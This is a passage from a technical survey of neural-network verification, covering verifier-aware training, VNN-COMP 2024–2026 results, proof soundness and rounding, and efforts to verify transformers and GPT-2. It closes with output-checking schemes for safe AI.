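A network trained on a verifier's bounds may become easy to verify only with that verifier. Gowal and colleagues noted in 2018 that several earlier studies had found this. To make their comparison fair, they checked every network with a mixed-integer solver instead of the bound used to train it.

Xiao and colleagues claimed to have avoided the problem. They described their stability training as universal, meaning that it would work with a broad range of training procedures and verifiers. Elsewhere in the paper, they made the narrower claim that the method speeds up any exact verifier based on linear or mixed-integer programming and should remain compatible with future improvements. Their experiments used one verifier, the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues.

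There is a good argument for the narrower claim, since any verifier that splits neurons has less to do when fewer neurons are unstable. In Li and Nguyen's experiments, added instability slowed four different verifiers, which supports this argument. But the benefit varies greatly. On the ACAS Xu networks, added instability barely slowed α,β-CROWN, which can split the input box instead. The sparse weights in Xiao and colleagues' networks are also less likely to help every verifier. They shrink a linear program directly, but scattered zeros do little to speed up a GPU that multiplies whole matrices.

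A network trained for a weaker verifier transfers easily to a stronger one. A branch-and-bound verifier, for example, can run interval bounds first, so it keeps every interval proof and may add more. The gain can be large. The MTL-IBP network for 2/255 was trained with interval bounds, and although interval bounds then verified none of the images, branch and bound verified 63%. When two verifiers use different relaxations and neither relaxation is always tighter, proofs from one are not guaranteed to carry over to the other. The failures that Xiao and colleagues cite occurred between verifiers of this kind.

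The competition provides some evidence about transfer between modern verifiers. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark has 60 images, ten for each of the six networks.

| Verifier | Proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 |

PyRAT found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but less than a quarter as many proofs. The difference was much smaller on the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, where PyRAT found 88 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 127. This could mean that lightly regularised networks suit α,β-CROWN in particular, or just that they need a strong verifier of any kind. Vibecheck's 22 proofs support the second explanation.

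The selection of images complicates the comparison. Kaulen chose them by how long α,β-CROWN had taken: for each network, two images that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. The benchmark therefore includes 24 images that α,β-CROWN had finished within 100 seconds and 18 on which it had timed out. Nobody chose images this way for the other verifiers.

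The competition also has a benchmark from the Technical University of Munich, with short time limits and networks trained by three methods, two of them meant to make verification easier. Nine of the twelve verifiers listed there proved between 19 and 25 properties. One would expect such a narrow spread if strong solvers added little on networks that are easy to verify, but the results are not broken down by training method, and most of the settled properties were false.

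Training can also fit a network to a verifier's mistakes. If the code that computes the bounds has an error, training to minimise those bounds may favour weights for which the error makes the bounds look better than they are. CT-BaB computes bounds in training with the same library that α,β-CROWN uses in the final proof, so such an error could go unnoticed in both stages. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the training objective and the verified property are written separately, they can differ, even for simple robustness. It proposes writing the property once, in a language that compiles to both. That would remove the mismatch but not errors in shared code, which are easier to catch if a verifier with different code checks the finished network.

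## What controlled comparisons and competitions show

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own methods, with networks and time limits they chose. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, runs verifiers from many groups on the same problems. Most of its benchmarks compare solvers on fixed networks. One also allows a comparison of networks trained in different ways, using the same solver.

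### How the competition works

*VNN-COMP 2024 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. Later reports use the same definitions. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally may not total more than six hours. The organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. Each team chooses its verifier's settings and whether to use a machine with a GPU or one with more processor cores.

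A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer costs 150, and no answer earns nothing. The competition has given no bonus for speed since 2025. On each benchmark the organisers rescale the points so that the best verifier gets 100. The main track of 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results, among others:

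| Verifier | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Because of the rescaling, a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The penalties for errors are also large. NeuralSAT settled 89% of the instances in the largest benchmark but scored zero on it because of 86 errors. Without penalties, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT.

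α,β-CROWN got full marks on 17 of the 24 benchmarks and lost points only on benchmarks that its own developers had proposed or helped to propose. There were at least seven of these, but they don't seem to explain its first place.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

The ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties have not changed since Reluplex, so they give the longest record of what better solvers achieve without changes to the networks. In 2017 Reluplex took from seconds to days per property and left five of its 171 cases unresolved. The competition uses a slightly larger set of 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each resolved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, including the property about strong turns that Reluplex could not resolve.

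Reluplex took 110 hours to check the first property on 41 networks. The 2026 results begin with 45 proved instances that appear to be this property on the 45 networks. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each, excluding startup time, which made it several thousand times as fast as Reluplex on average.

Hardware accounts for some of this. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU and 32 virtual processors. A fairer comparison is with nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University that ran on 64 virtual processors without a GPU. It took about eight minutes for the same 45 instances, or roughly 11 seconds each, while Reluplex took more than two and a half hours each. Even if Reluplex used one processor core and nnenum made perfect use of all 64, nnenum would be over ten times as fast per core. Newer processors could explain part of that difference. The best evidence that algorithms matter is still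 the test by Bunel and colleagues, in which branch and bound beat Reluplex on the same machine.

Verifying these networks is now routine enough to be taught in a software tutorial. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example for MATLAB users, available since release R2026a. The original properties have become too easy for research, and the 2026 competition added harder problems about the same system. On one new set, called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38.

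### Benchmarks that return each year

Several other benchmarks have returned year after year, but they have changed, so a difference in the number of solved instances can come from changes to the benchmark as well as from the solver. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, introduced in 2022, originally had four networks, of which two remain. For some problems, the proposers have shortened the time limits in response to earlier results. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track year-to-year progress.

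Many benchmarks also no longer distinguish between good solvers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Nine verifiers settled all 60 instances about an aircraft taxiing controller, and seven settled all 62 about the remaining life of aircraft parts. Solvers can still improve on image classifiers with many inputs. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 instances on CIFAR-100 and 177 of 200 on Tiny ImageNet.

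Kaulen and colleagues list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for the 2025 competition as Ladner and colleagues do for 2026, which makes the tool an accidental control. It fell from second place to fourth as PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck overtook it. This doesn't prove that the rest of the field improved, because the benchmarks and the rules for checking counterexamples also changed.

### How much branching adds

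SuperSimple is a minimal verifier that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline. It runs a gradient attack to look for a counterexample, then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN. It never splits the problem into cases, so it returns "unknown" if these bounds do not prove the property.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. So a simple attack is enough to refute most of the false properties in the competition, but most of the proofs need more than one round of bounds. The gap between the two verifiers varies widely across benchmarks. The table below also includes Agate, an early-stage verifier that uses plain interval arithmetic but splits the input box.

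| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | Agate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 54 | 85 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 418 | 161 | 162 |
| Networks used inside computer systems | 1–308 | 194 | 26 | 0 |
| Distorted digits | 792 | 64 | 53 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 121 | 120 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 127 | 0 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9,408 | 139 | 0 | – |

With five inputs, Agate, which combines the crudest bounds with splitting, produced more proofs than much better bounds without splitting. With 30 inputs the two approaches produced the same number, and with hundreds of inputs Agate proved nothing. Branching was barely needed on the malware classifiers, where SuperSimple missed only one proof without it.

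The zeros for SuperSimple on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are misleading. The proposers had removed every image that CROWN alone could verify, to make the benchmarks harder. On a random sample of images, SuperSimple would have verified some, and branching would have looked less important. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, a serious handicap on large image networks with a 100-second limit. α,β-CROWN finished some of the CIFAR-100 proofs in under five seconds, so a baseline on the same hardware might have completed a few of them.

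Even with these caveats, branching clearly matters on networks of a few thousand parameters with wide input regions. SuperSimple found less than 40% of the proofs on each of two such benchmarks, ACAS Xu and the sentence classifiers. Both are small enough for a machine without a GPU, and their proposers describe no such filtering.

### One architecture, three ways of training

The reverse experiment would test the design route by varying the training while keeping the solver, images and architecture the same. The Technical University of Munich benchmark mentioned in the previous section, named after the group's verifier CORA, comes close. It uses one architecture, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, on three datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). For each dataset, the group trained one network with ordinary training, one with interval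 bound propagation, and one with set-based training, which passes a whole set of inputs through the network at each step and trains on the resulting set of outputs. The benchmark therefore has nine networks, with 180 instances and about 30 seconds allowed for each instance.

The published results are not labeled by training method. But the 180 instances cover 60 properties, and the results follow a cycle of three, so each property seems to have been tried on three differently trained networks in turn. The table below labels the networks A, B and C and counts an instance as settled if any verifier settled it.

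| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 18 refuted, 2 open | 1 refuted, 19 open | 20 proved |
| Second dataset | 20 refuted | 20 refuted | 20 refuted |
| Third dataset | 19 refuted, 1 open | 18 refuted, 2 open | 6 proved, 11 refuted, 3 open |

Using α,β-CROWN alone would change only the last cell, from six proofs to five. The solver is therefore effectively fixed, and all 26 proofs are for the networks in column C.

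The most striking contrast is between networks B and C on the first dataset. On B, the verifiers found a counterexample for only one of the 20 images and proved robustness for none, though B may well be robust on most of the other 19. On C, they proved robustness for all 20. SuperSimple proved 19 of these without splitting, in under 20 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN typically took about one second. The choice of solver made almost no difference on either network, because B was too hard for all the solvers and C was easy for nearly all of them. This also explains why most verifiers had similar numbers of proofs on this benchmark.

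Redesigned training doesn't always have this effect. On the second dataset, the verifiers found a counterexample for every image on all three networks, so no solver could have proved these networks robust at the radius tested.

The experiment is small, with 20 images per network, and its 30-second limit favours networks that are quick to verify. A larger weakness is that Ladner and colleagues don't report the nine networks' accuracy, so C may be easier to verify partly because it is worse at its task. The networks come from an early round of experiments for *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024), whose published tests use a larger convolutional network. In those tests, interval training and SABR made networks much easier to verify than adversarial training did, but lowered their ordinary accuracy. Set-based training fell in between on both measures.

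Another benchmark tests one of the 2018 design proposals, binarised networks. Its networks recognise traffic signs and have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. Only three verifiers settled any of the 45 instances, and they did so only by finding counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, so at most nine of the properties could be true. Nobody entered a solver with built-in counting constraints like Jia and Rinard's, the type best suited to such networks.

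### Benchmarks that mix the two routes

It is tempting to credit the competition results entirely to better solvers, but many of the networks had been made easier to verify before any solver saw them:

- **CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet:** the developers used CROWN's bounds during training.
- **Sentence classifiers:** the proposers used adversarial training on the same kind of input regions that the verifiers later check.
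- **Object detection:** the proposers replaced the main part of a standard detector with a much smaller network, and trained it with attacks and an ℓ1 penalty on the weights.
- **Drone stability:** the controller comes from CT-BaB, the method with branch and bound inside training. The proposers also replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so that the verifier meets no other nonlinear functions.

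Challenging Certified Training, described in the previous section, belongs on the same list. Two verifiers can still be compared fairly on these networks, but the number of CIFAR-100 proofs measures what a solver can do on networks already designed to be verified. It would probably be much lower on ordinarily trained networks.

Filtering out easy images, by contrast, makes solvers look weaker than they would on a random sample, and makes the difference between a good solver and a basic one look larger. The ReluSplitter problems go further, using networks rewritten specifically to slow verifiers down. Because the results are distorted in both directions, the share of instances settled in the competition is a poor estimate of the share of properties one could prove for a typical network.

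### A competitive verifier in two months

Vibecheck, the verifier that took second place in 2026, contains little code written by hand. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running the model Claude Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers describe as "maybe new".

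Vibecheck scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN, which builds on a series of papers going back to 2018. Vibecheck made no errors in the main track. The same group also entered its older verifier, nnenum, which scored 489.3. The gap between the group's two scores exaggerates the difference between the tools, because nnenum ran without a GPU, supports fewer kinds of network and lost many points to errors. Still, Vibecheck's result shows that a small team can now catch up quickly.

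Several conditions made this easier than building a solver from scratch. Bak wrote nnenum and helps to organise the competition, so the project had expertise. Most of the methods on Vibecheck's list were already published, and some had open code. Earlier competitions had also left thousands of test problems, many with known answers, that an agent can use to check its work automatically. The result is strong evidence that implementing known methods now takes little work, but weaker evidence about how much work it takes to find better ones.

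Faster implementation still strengthens the case for better solvers. In 2018 a specialised solver was a research project, so it made sense to ask whether changing the network would be less work. If two people can build a general verifier in two months, a company could plausibly afford one tailored to its own controller and properties. Designing networks to be verified benefits less, because its main drawback is often lost accuracy, which faster programming doesn't reduce.

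Vibecheck's results also give some evidence that a network trained for one verifier can suit another. The controller in the drone stability benchmark was trained with α,β-CROWN's own library, yet Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties and was usually faster than α,β-CROWN. The redesigned network could therefore be verified without the code it was trained with, but it still needed a strong solver, since no verifier other than these two proved any of the properties.

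### What a proof is worth

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier that answers "proved" gives no such evidence, and the competition's organisers accept the answer unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample.

SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples the network at many points, searches near the most extreme outputs, and answers "proved" if it finds no violation. Although its developer says openly that these answers are unsound, the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and recorded only two errors. Those 204 answers are probably correct, but they are not proofs in the sense used here. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, also includes one method with only probabilistic guarantees, and the results do not show which of its answers depend on that method.

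The scoring rewards some guessing. A correct answer scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing "proved" raises the expected score if the chance of a counterexample being found is below one in 16. That chance is lower on a benchmark whose proposers have removed the images with known counterexamples.

One such benchmark uses small image transformers. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, returned "proved" on all 200 instances and received full marks. α,β-CROWN returned "proved" on 123 and lost 38.5 points, more than two thirds of its total loss in the main track. On CIFAR-100, however, ACT had only 35 proofs, while α,β-CROWN had 127. ACT may have a much better method for the transformers, or some of its extra proofs may be wrong. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, because they filtered out most of the false properties.

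The number of recorded errors is also hard to interpret. Agate had 955, which its developer blames at least partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Such a bug endangers nobody, but a false proof could endanger people. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together, so NeuralSAT's 94 errors and nnenum's 58 could be of either kind.

#### Problems with hidden counterexamples

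A better test uses problems whose answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench, built by the developers of α,β-CROWN, contains networks trained to have hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. It can catch a verifier that wrongly claims to have proved such a property, even if no other verifier finds the counterexample.

The counterexamples were hidden well enough that SuperSimple's gradient attack found none in the 60 instances of 2026. PyRAT found 7, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. Five verifiers proved 14 properties each. Of these, Vibecheck, PyRAT and CORA made no errors, while NeuralSAT made eight. α,β-CROWN made one, its only error in the main track, on the benchmark its own team had proposed.

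Another benchmark turns random logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a newer verifier called Bright answered all 100 instances correctly, while CORA made one error and SuperSimple made 14. These tests make it reasonable to trust the leading verifiers on simple ReLU networks, but they cover only 160 instances in total and would not reveal a bug in how a verifier handles a rarer operation.

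#### Rounding

Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds. The competition's organisers also had to deal with rounding when they checked counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits. In the running example, y never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the property y ≤ 2 is true. But x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0 give y = 2.0002. Under a tolerance of that size, the organisers would have had to accept both the proof and the counterexample.

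Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to overrule another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The fixed program also rounds, so a borderline counterexample may be valid on one computer but not on another.

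Verifiers also round in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers guarantee soundness under rounding only when it runs on the CPU. They entered it in the competition on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so some of its newer proofs may lack that guarantee. Modern verifiers get much of their speed from GPUs, often using 32-bit numbers, and this may make their proofs less certain.

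The practical danger of rounding errors depends on the margin by which a property holds. If the true maximum is 2 and the property is y ≤ 2.5, rounding errors of a millionth make no difference. They matter when a property barely holds, or when somebody deliberately searches for inputs where the rounding goes wrong. A developer can guard against both by bounding the rounding error of the exact program that will be deployed and proving the property with at least that much margin.

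#### Proofs that another program can check

The most thorough remedy is for the verifier to write down its reasoning, so that a much simpler program can check it. For y ≤ 2.5 in the running example, branch and bound needed three cases. A written proof would list them, each with the inequalities to add up:

1. **h1 inactive:** y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Half of x1 ≤ 1 plus half of −x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
2. **h1 and h2 active:** y = 2·x1. Twice x1 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
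3. **h1 active, h2 inactive:** y = x1 + x2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms each line on the left, does the additions and checks that the three cases cover every possibility. It doesn't have to search for good splits or multipliers, so it can use exact fractions and be short enough for people to inspect or even verify formally. A bug in the verifier would then lead to a rejected proof instead of a false guarantee. When Yang and colleagues checked proofs for binarised networks, they found a bug that ordinary testing had not easily revealed.

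The developers of Marabou and of NeuralSAT have worked on producing such proofs. The competition does not yet require them, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. One obstacle is size, because a proof needs an entry for every case that remains after splitting. Zhou and colleagues' verification of the simulated quadrotor went through more than a billion subproblems, and a proof of that length would be hard to store and slow to check.

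Easier networks would help here even when a solver is fast enough without them. In the shifted version of the example, both neurons are stable, and the whole proof of y ≤ 6.5 is that y = 2·x1 + 4 and x1 ≤ 1. Network C in the Munich benchmark is a similar real case. A single round of bounds without splitting was enough for 19 of its 20 images on the first dataset.

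## How far either route reaches for transformers and other large models

Most of the competition's networks have fewer than ten million parameters (weights and biases), while current language models have many billions. Verifiers are far from handling even the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, although it has fewer parameters than one of the competition's networks, the image classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million.

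### What the parameter count leaves out

Ladner and colleagues list the size of each network in the 2026 competition next to the number of inputs that matter to it.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| Lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
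| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |

Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to vary. The network's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons, and the rest stay constant. The pixel's influence spreads in later layers, but the input region still has only three dimensions, one for each colour value. Most of VGG-16's parameters also add little to the difficulty of verification, because about 124 million of them are in the last three layers, which contain only 8,192 ReLUs.

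The image generators produce a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. Their five inputs are that distance and four noise values, each confined to a narrow range, so a verifier can split the input box as it does for ACAS Xu. The vision transformers have about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest generator, but every pixel of their input image can change.

### What makes attention hard to bound

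A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and small patches in an image. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. Attention layers then let the tokens exchange information. From each token's vector, the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying with weight matrices. For token i it then does the following:

1. Compute a score for every token j: aᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the query.
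2. Turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function: sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (exp(aᵢ₁) + … + exp(aᵢₙ)).
3. Output the weighted average sᵢ₁v₁ + … + sᵢₙvₙ.

An ordinary layer multiplies unknown values by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies unknown values by each other in its first and third steps. Suppose a query q and a key k both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product x² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1. Linear bounds that treat q and k as separate variables also lose information. The two tightest planes below the product are q + k − 1 and −q − k − 1, and at x = 0 both give −1, although the product is 0. As with smooth activation functions, splitting the range narrows the gap but never closes it. Each score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 such products.

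Softmax introduces exponentials and a division, and its weights depend on one another because they sum to 1. Suppose two tokens have the values 10 and 11, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The output then lies between 10.4 and 10.6. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives 8.4 to 12.6, a range 21 times as wide.

Layer normalisation causes a third problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the vector's standard deviation, which depends on the input. If an entry lies 0.1 above the mean and the verifier can only bound the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, the result could be anything from 0.1 to 1. Batch normalisation, an older alternative, divides by constants that stay fixed after training, so it is linear and a verifier can merge it into the neighbouring layer.

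### Transformers redesigned for the solver

The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer benchmark, used batch normalisation for this reason. It also made its two networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). The standard ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as either benchmark network. The team trained both networks against attacks, and one partly on interval bounds. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

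α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of the benchmark's 200 images at a radius of 1/255. The team had removed both the images that simple bounds could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample, so this share says little about a random sample. The proofs needed both a strong solver and a network designed for it, at a size far below anything in common use.

Solvers for attention are still improving. A verifier can choose among many valid linear bounds for a product, and earlier work fixed the choice by minimising an average gap. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the bounds adjustable, much as α-CROWN does with the slopes for ReLUs. The method verified many instances that earlier methods could not. Its bounds were also tighter, by a margin that grew with the depth of the network, which is encouraging because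 loose bounds hinder verification most in deep networks.

Text is also difficult because an edit can change the number of tokens. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024) handled such edits by rewriting a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*.

### What has been proved about GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the furthest-reaching attempt to verify a pretrained language model. It allows every number in every token's embedding to change by up to ε. The method describes the possible values with polynomials, so it can represent products of queries and keys exactly, and it keeps the constraint that attention weights sum to 1. To handle many layers, it approximates them with a linear function around the original input and adds an allowance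 for the error.

| Model and claim | ε | Certified | Not broken by attack | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny: label of a film review | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2, first layer: which token gets most attention | 0.001 | 70% | 73% | 5 s |
| GPT-2, second layer: same | 0.001 | 48% | 78% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer: same | 0.0005 | 41% | 91% | 2,700 s |
| GPT-2: next token, among 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 s |
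| GPT-2: next token, whole vocabulary | 0.002 | 40% | – | – |

The GPT-2 model tested has 124 million parameters, and GPT-2 medium has 355 million. The second-layer check took more than a hundred times as long on the larger model, even at half the radius. The second-layer tests used inputs of only eight tokens.

The last row is the full claim about the model's output, and it holds for 20 of 50 samples. Zhang and colleagues call their results sound, but this result depends on an error allowance estimated from samples and then doubled. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which makes a mistake less likely but is not proof in the sense used for α,β-CROWN or Reluplex. Zhang and colleagues also have a formula that safely bounds the error, but it gives looser results.

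The small radius is a bigger limitation. By their own calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so the certified box contains no text except the original. If a user can only type words, the certificate shows nothing that running the model once wouldn't. It could still help with small numerical disturbances inside the computer.

### More GPUs

Bound propagation keeps a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds in the memory of one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques used to train large models to spread this data across two GPUs.

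Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficients across GPUs. On a network with about a billion weights in one layer, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. However, it uses interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons to limit traffic between the GPUs. This left the bounds unchanged on a two-layer digit classifier, but changed them by up to 792 on a six-layer one, making them useless.

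Fully sharded data parallelism splits the weights across GPUs and assembles one layer at a time. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a branch-and-bound proof on a CIFAR-100 classifier from the competition. The proof shows that the technique works with branch and bound, but the network has fewer than 4 million parameters, so the result doesn't extend the range of networks that verifiers can handle.

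During branch and bound, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes for each neuron, and dividing the weights does little to reduce that. Memory for weights is unlikely to be the main obstacle for transformers, since the competition's vision transformers need only about 0.3 megabytes for theirs and are still hard to verify.

The developers of NeuralSAT are working on a better way to represent sets of values inside such models. Ladner and colleagues cite the developers' *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, September 2026). An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes, that a verifier uses to enclose the possible values. The name suggests that this one uses zonotopes, which can record that several values rise and fall together.

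### Verifying a model block by block

Large models can also be verified in pieces. Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they check GPT-2 one layer at a time. They do this to test tools that researchers use to interpret language models. These tools replace part of a layer with a simpler stand-in network whose neurons are meant to correspond to recognisable concepts. The verifier bounds how far the stand-in's output can differ from the original's over a set of inputs to that layer.

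Training one stand-in on verified bounds cut the certified difference by about 90%. But Ladner and Althoff built each layer's input set by running the model on a sample of altered sentences and enclosing the internal values they observed, so other allowed sentences might produce values outside that set.

Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap by linking the blocks. If the verifier proves that each block's outputs fit inside the next block's input box, the separate proofs combine into one proof about the whole model. The work would then grow with the number of blocks, and no single query would have to cover them all. So far the outputs don't fit. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the set the verifier could handle was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining blocks until they fit. They also call for language models designed with verification in mind, which would extend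 the second route of 2018 to models that nobody has yet built that way.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to help find a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on a task. To check a candidate, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with shared inputs, then use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs. Their experiments cover standard image networks from the verification literature.

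### Short proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

Understanding how a network works can also make the proof shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small one-layer transformers to output the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible lists.

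With four positions and 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists. The longest proof runs the model on every list. But people could understand how the models worked. The models paid more attention to larger numbers, then copied the number that got the most attention. A shorter proof can check these two steps separately, by showing that a larger number always gets enough more attention than a smaller one and that copying works for each number. This requires checking only small combinations of numbers, such as the 4,096 pairs, rather than every list.

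Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave tighter bounds. The difficulty was what they called structureless errors. A trained network never exactly follows the simple procedure used to explain it, and the parts of its weights that the procedure doesn't explain have no pattern that a short proof could exploit. The proof has to use the worst case for each part, and the errors add up.

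That problem is likely to be much worse in a language model. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so even checking every pair would involve about 2.5 billion cases, and nobody can describe most of what the model does as simply as "copy the largest number". General solvers largely treat the weights as arbitrary, and this approach is valuable because it doesn't. But it requires finding explanations of what the model does, which may be just as hard as finding case splits.

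### Checking the output

If a network is too large to verify, one can try to verify what it produces. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a general scheme of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex and the 2018 paper, was one of the authors. The scheme has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
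- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a **verifier**, which proves that the system's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model.

One version of the scheme puts a gatekeeper between an untrusted AI system and the world. For collision avoidance, the world model would be equations of motion for both aircraft, with limits on how sharply the other aircraft can turn. The specification might require at least 500 feet between them. Before the aircraft follows any advice, the gatekeeper must prove that doing so keeps this distance. If it can't, it falls back on a manoeuvre already known to be safe. The network could have any number of parameters, since the proof depends only on the advice it gives.

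Checking an AI model's output instead of verifying the model itself already works in mathematics, where there is no physical world to model. Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to write formal versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so they did not need to verify the AI model.

Outside mathematics and software, the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the other aircraft turns more sharply than the equations allow, the proof no longer applies. Aircraft motion is well understood, but a gatekeeper for medical advice would need a model of the human body, and one for persuasive writing would need a model of its readers. Dalrymple and colleagues hope AI can help build such models, but people would still have to judge whether they are accurate. A cautious gatekeeper could also reject so many actions that nobody would want to use the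 system.

Statistical guarantees are a less demanding goal. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rigorous bounds on how often a language model behaves unsafely, instead of proofs that it never does. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that NNV's probabilistic method works by sampling, so its computation time depends only on how long the network takes to run.

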